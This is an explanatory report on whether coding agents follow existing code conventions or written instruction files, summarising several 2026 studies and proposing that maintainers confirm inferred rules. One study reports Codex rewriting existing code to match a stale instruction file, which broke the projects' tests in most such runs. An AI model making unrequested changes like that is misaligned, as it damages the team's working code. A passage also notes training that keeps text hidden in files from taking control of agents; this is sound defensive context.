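Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, ran 5,625 trials to find out what coding agents follow when existing code and new wishes conflict. In most trials, the agent worked on a small program for managing tasks and projects, and had to add a function that looks up one task. In each trial, the agent could handle one detail in two ways, and the tests accepted both. One choice was whether to return a task's identifier as a number (1) or as text ("1"). The other five were how to capitalise field names, how to name yes-or-no values,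 whether to wrap the result in an outer layer labelled "data", where to handle errors, and whether to use a lookup table or a chain of conditions.

The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol. When the program contained no similar functions, all four had the same default for each choice and used it in 359 of 360 trials. The researchers then restored six existing functions, all written contrary to these defaults, and the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. The researchers had told the agents to follow the project's conventions without saying what these were, so the result shows how well agents detect a convention, but not whether they would follow it unasked.

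Three of the six functions dealt with tasks, like the new one, and three dealt with projects. The researchers labelled one option in each pair the alternative and varied which functions used it:

| Existing functions that used the alternative | Trials in which the agent adopted it |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 360 |
| One task function | 74 of 359 (21%) |
| Two task functions | 175 of 360 (49%) |
| All three task functions | 347 of 360 (96%) |
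| All three project functions | 13 of 360 (4%) |

The agents did not simply overlook the project functions. Sonnet read the project files in 45 trials, and in 22 of these it discussed the conflicting formats before following the task functions anyway.

Even among the task functions, where a convention appeared could matter more than how many functions used it. Sonnet adopted a different capitalisation in 11 of 15 trials when only the function that lists tasks used it, but in none when the other two task functions did. Opus showed no clear effect in the one choice tested. Zhu and colleagues did not establish why the listing function had so much influence. An agent that behaves like this can copy a single file instead of following the convention a team uses in most places.

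In the last stage, all six functions used one option, and the researchers asked for the other. They tested two agents on two of the choices and counted a trial as a success if the code passed the tests and used the requested option.

| Guidance | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A code example | 38 |
| A written rule | 59 |
| Both | 60 |

GPT-6 Sol followed the code example in all 30 trials, but Sonnet did so in only 8 of 30. The written rule included a statement that it took precedence over the existing code, and the example had no such statement. Some of the rule's advantage may come from that stated priority.

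The researchers repeated part of the experiment in four open-source repositories written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They asked for the "data" layer where the existing code did not use it. A rule in the project's instruction file raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

### From existing code to past decisions

The agents in these trials saw code, not accept and reject labels, so the percentages don't measure how an agent would use a decision history. But most of a project's code is there because the team accepted it, so an agent that imitates the code is learning from the team's acceptances. Rejected changes don't appear in the code. An agent could read the small-device team's entire library without discovering that the team had turned down three large packages.

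A decision history adds those rejections and the date of each decision. Like the code example in the last stage, it still shows only what the team did once, not whether that should settle the next case. If the team wants something new, there may be no precedent for it. Nothing the agents could read pointed to the requested option, so the result of 0 out of 60 without guidance is unsurprising.

### What decisions leave out

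The small-device team rejected a chart export because its package was too large for a door lock. A contributor might later propose adding the same feature, with the same package, to the phone app that controls the lock. Anyone who knows why the team rejected the export can see that the reason doesn't apply to the app, but an agent given only the decision has just a record that the team refused this feature and package.

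The history may not show where a preference applies either. The team might limit the size of what it installs on devices but allow any package in its testing tools. If nobody has proposed a package for testing, no decision records the exception. Agents may also apply a preference too narrowly. In the trials above, they followed the convention in the functions closest to their task and ignored a different one in the project functions. If the small-device team wanted a new style of error message everywhere but had so far adopted it only in its temperature code, an agent working on the humidity code might keep the old style.

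Some decisions depend on which of two aims matters more. Suppose a fix for a security hole adds 600 KB to the library. The team would accept it and remove something else, because a security hole is worse than a missing feature. If size and security have never conflicted before, the history contains no evidence of this priority, which the team could have stated as "security comes before size."

A model that infers intent from a team's accept and reject history can't detect a change of direction at first. If the team decides on Monday to store temperatures as whole numbers instead of decimals, every function in the library and every past decision will still favour decimals on Tuesday. Giving recent decisions more weight won't help until the team has made some under the new policy.

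People can also read a written rule and argue with it. If Carla thinks the size limit is out of date, she can propose a change to the contribution guide, and her colleagues can discuss it. If the limit exists only in a model's weights, she may notice only that the agent never proposes large features. A contributor whose requests always end up at the bottom of the queue wouldn't know what to object to.

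### Habits that a history teaches

All three contributors of rejected packages were newcomers, so a model may learn to predict rejection for newcomers. If the team uses that model to sort its review queue, the predictions can themselves lead to more rejections. Suppose maintainers accept 60% of the newcomers' requests they read, and the requests they don't read close after a period of inactivity. If maintainers read 90% of newcomers' requests, they accept 54% of the total. If the tool moves newcomers down the queue and maintainers read only half, the acceptance rate falls to 30%, although the code is no worse. A model retrained on the new decisions will then rank newcomers even lower.

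Terrell, Kofink and colleagues found signs of bias against women outsiders, and a model could learn that bias the same way. Few teams would write "review newcomers last" in a contribution guide, but written rules don't guarantee fair treatment. A team may require "high-quality" code from everyone but apply the standard more strictly to strangers.

A model that learns from code can also pick up habits the team is trying to break. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) describe a project that told agents not to use a certain data-format package in its main code. The code already imported that package in 107 places, so an agent that learned only from the code would probably have used it again.

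### What written rules leave out

In Russo's sample of repositories with many agent requests, 53.5% gave agents instructions, but only 2.2% said whether or how agents may contribute. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, a broader census, found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars.

The files often leave out reasons and exceptions, which a decision history also omits. In the census, 82.9% of the sets of instructions give at least one reason, but 74.0% of individual directives have none. Only about half of the repositories state an exception anywhere. If the small-device team writes "no new dependencies" without the reason, an agent will be no better prepared for the 10 KB package that replaces 200 KB of code than if it had inferred the same rule.

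No file covers everything. Even the most common specific subject in the census, checking work before declaring it finished, is the subject of a rule in only 49.7% of repositories. This figure is approximate because language models classified the statements and often disagreed with a human reviewer about their subjects.

Taste is especially hard to write down. About 40% of the repositories in the census have at least one vague directive. For example, an instruction to match the style of the library helps only someone who already knows the style. Inference has an advantage here, since the agents in *Precedent or Intent?* picked up conventions nobody had described to them from a few nearby functions.

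Agents don't follow every rule they receive. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, used small programs to check whether 6,541 commits by agents complied with instructions from 268 repositories. The agents complied more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and others they essentially never followed. Compliance also differed by agent and by type of instruction.

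Written rules can also go out of date. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a specification that still listed old data fields after the developers had replaced them. An agent followed the specification and connected new calculations to the old system. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the error.

Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 statements about where files and folders are, all correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months. In that time, 2.6% became wrong because someone removed the file or folder. Developers or their agents corrected 61% of these, mostly in the same commit that changed the code, and the rest tended to stay wrong.

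Of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the code already broke at least 33 (18%) on the day someone wrote them, and nearly all of these stayed broken. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One instruction file told agents not to use MUI, a library of interface components, because the team was removing it. The code imported MUI in 132 places when the rule appeared and in 74 places at the end of the study.

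Such a rule is a good record of what the team wants, even though it describes the code poorly. An agent could not have inferred it from code full of MUI. But most of the files did not mark these rules as goals. Ghimire and Damian suggest that teams state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

### When the file and the code disagree

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, studied the opposite case, where the code was current and the instruction file was out of date. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project.

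The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the projects' own tests then failed in 17 of those. Together with *Precedent or Intent?*, these results suggest that agents imitate the code when there is no written rule, but usually follow a written rule even if it is outdated.

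Xu and Wu argue that this happens because the agent software presents the file to the model as an instruction and the code only as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. The same training gives an outdated instruction priority over current code.

The researchers then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agents to follow the existing code whenever it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs with the sentence, and all the tests passed.

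In the project that was removing MUI, however, agents that followed the same sentence would keep using the library. The two situations look alike to an agent because in both the code doesn't match the file. Xu and Wu tested only the situation in which a team has changed its code and forgotten to update the file, not the one in which it has decided on a change and hasn't finished making it in the code.

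Dates could help an agent tell whether an instruction that contradicts the code is a leftover or a plan. It is probably a leftover if it is older than the code, and more likely a plan if it is newer. This won't always work, since someone may copy an old instruction into a new file. Reporting the conflict is useful either way, because a maintainer usually knows which it is.

### Do instruction files improve results?

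*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories. The agents had the developers' own instruction file, a model-generated one, or none. Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by about 2 percentage points on average, and the generated files lowered it by about 2. Either difference could be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. On these tasks, the generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

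The agents acted on the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only requirements an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the repository.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on correctness. Claude Code passed the tests in 53% of runs without an instruction file and 56% with one, while Codex passed in 59% without one and 57% with one. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study would have missed even a 30-point difference more than 40% of the time. Khatri also examined attempts that nearly passed and attributed their failures to implementation mistakes that the file could not have prevented.

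Some instructions may still save time. One project's file included a warning that its full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner, though this covers only five tasks. According to Voria and colleagues, Lulla and colleagues found that agents finished 28.6% faster and used 16.6% fewer tokens when a project had an AGENTS.md file. The evidence on whether such files save time and tokens is therefore mixed, perhaps because a warning about a slow command reduces work while an instruction to run extra checks adds it.

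These studies mostly measure whether code passes tests. In *Precedent or Intent?*, both options passed the tests, so test scores alone would have shown no benefit from a rule that changed nearly every outcome. RepoNorm's clearest gains were also in compliance with a project's norms, not in test results.

Acceptance by the team would be a more direct measure. Farrag cites a study by Arabat and Sayagh in which adding an instruction file raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others. Russo found that accounting for instruction files and policies changed the between-repository variance in agents' outcomes by less than 2.5%, but he recorded only whether a repository had them, not what they contained, and policies were too rare to test properly.

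### Asking the team to confirm a draft

A team could combine the two approaches by having a model infer a draft rule, show the decisions behind it and ask the maintainers whether it is right. For the small-device team, the draft might look like this:

| Part of the draft | What the maintainers see |
|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Reject changes that add an outside package |
| Decisions that support it | Three rejections, of changes adding 650, 900 and 1,400 KB |
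| Decisions that contradict it | None |
| Reason for doubt | All three changes were large and came from newcomers |
| Question | Would you accept a 10 KB package that replaced 200 KB of your own code? |

A maintainer might answer, "Yes, we only care about size, because the locks have so little storage." This short reply corrects the rule and gives the reason for it. If answering takes two minutes and a wrong guess wastes a 20-minute review, the question is worth asking when the agent has more than a 10% chance of guessing wrong. The threshold is lower if the answer will also guide later changes.

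The evidence for this approach is indirect. Ghimire and Damian used a program to find rules that the code had broken from the start. It flagged 51, but the people who checked them, who were researchers and not members of the teams, confirmed only 33. In most of the other cases, the program had misunderstood the rule, for example by missing an exception recorded in another settings file.

Wojtowicz and colleagues came closer to testing confirmation, but their participants corrected only statements about their own choices, not a team's. RepoNorm, the system used by He and colleagues, kept the evidence for each norm and marked the norm as accepted, rejected or in need of review, but it made these judgements itself. Xu and Wu's agents reported conflicts, but the projects were built for the experiment and had no team to resolve them.

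A direct test would give agents no rules, inferred rules, or inferred rules the team had corrected. Maintainers would judge the resulting changes without knowing which rules, if any, the agent had been given. The researchers would also have to count the time the team spent correcting rules, since a small improvement might not be worth hours of answering questions.

A busy maintainer could also easily approve a sensible-looking draft without thinking about it, including unsourced additions like those in Kleene's rules. A draft should therefore separate what the team decided from what the model added. Asking maintainers a concrete question about an unusual case also makes it harder for them to agree automatically.

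One maintainer's approval doesn't make a rule the team's intent. The tool could submit the draft as a pull request to the contribution guide, so that colleagues and outside contributors could object. If the draft included a rule that newcomers' changes need extra scrutiny, newcomers could at least see it.

The history remains useful after the team confirms a rule. If maintainers later accept three changes that the rule forbids, the tool can show them those decisions and prompt them to say whether the rule has changed. For style that nobody can define, the tool could prompt maintainers to choose a few accepted changes as examples for new code, without requiring them to explain what makes those changes good.
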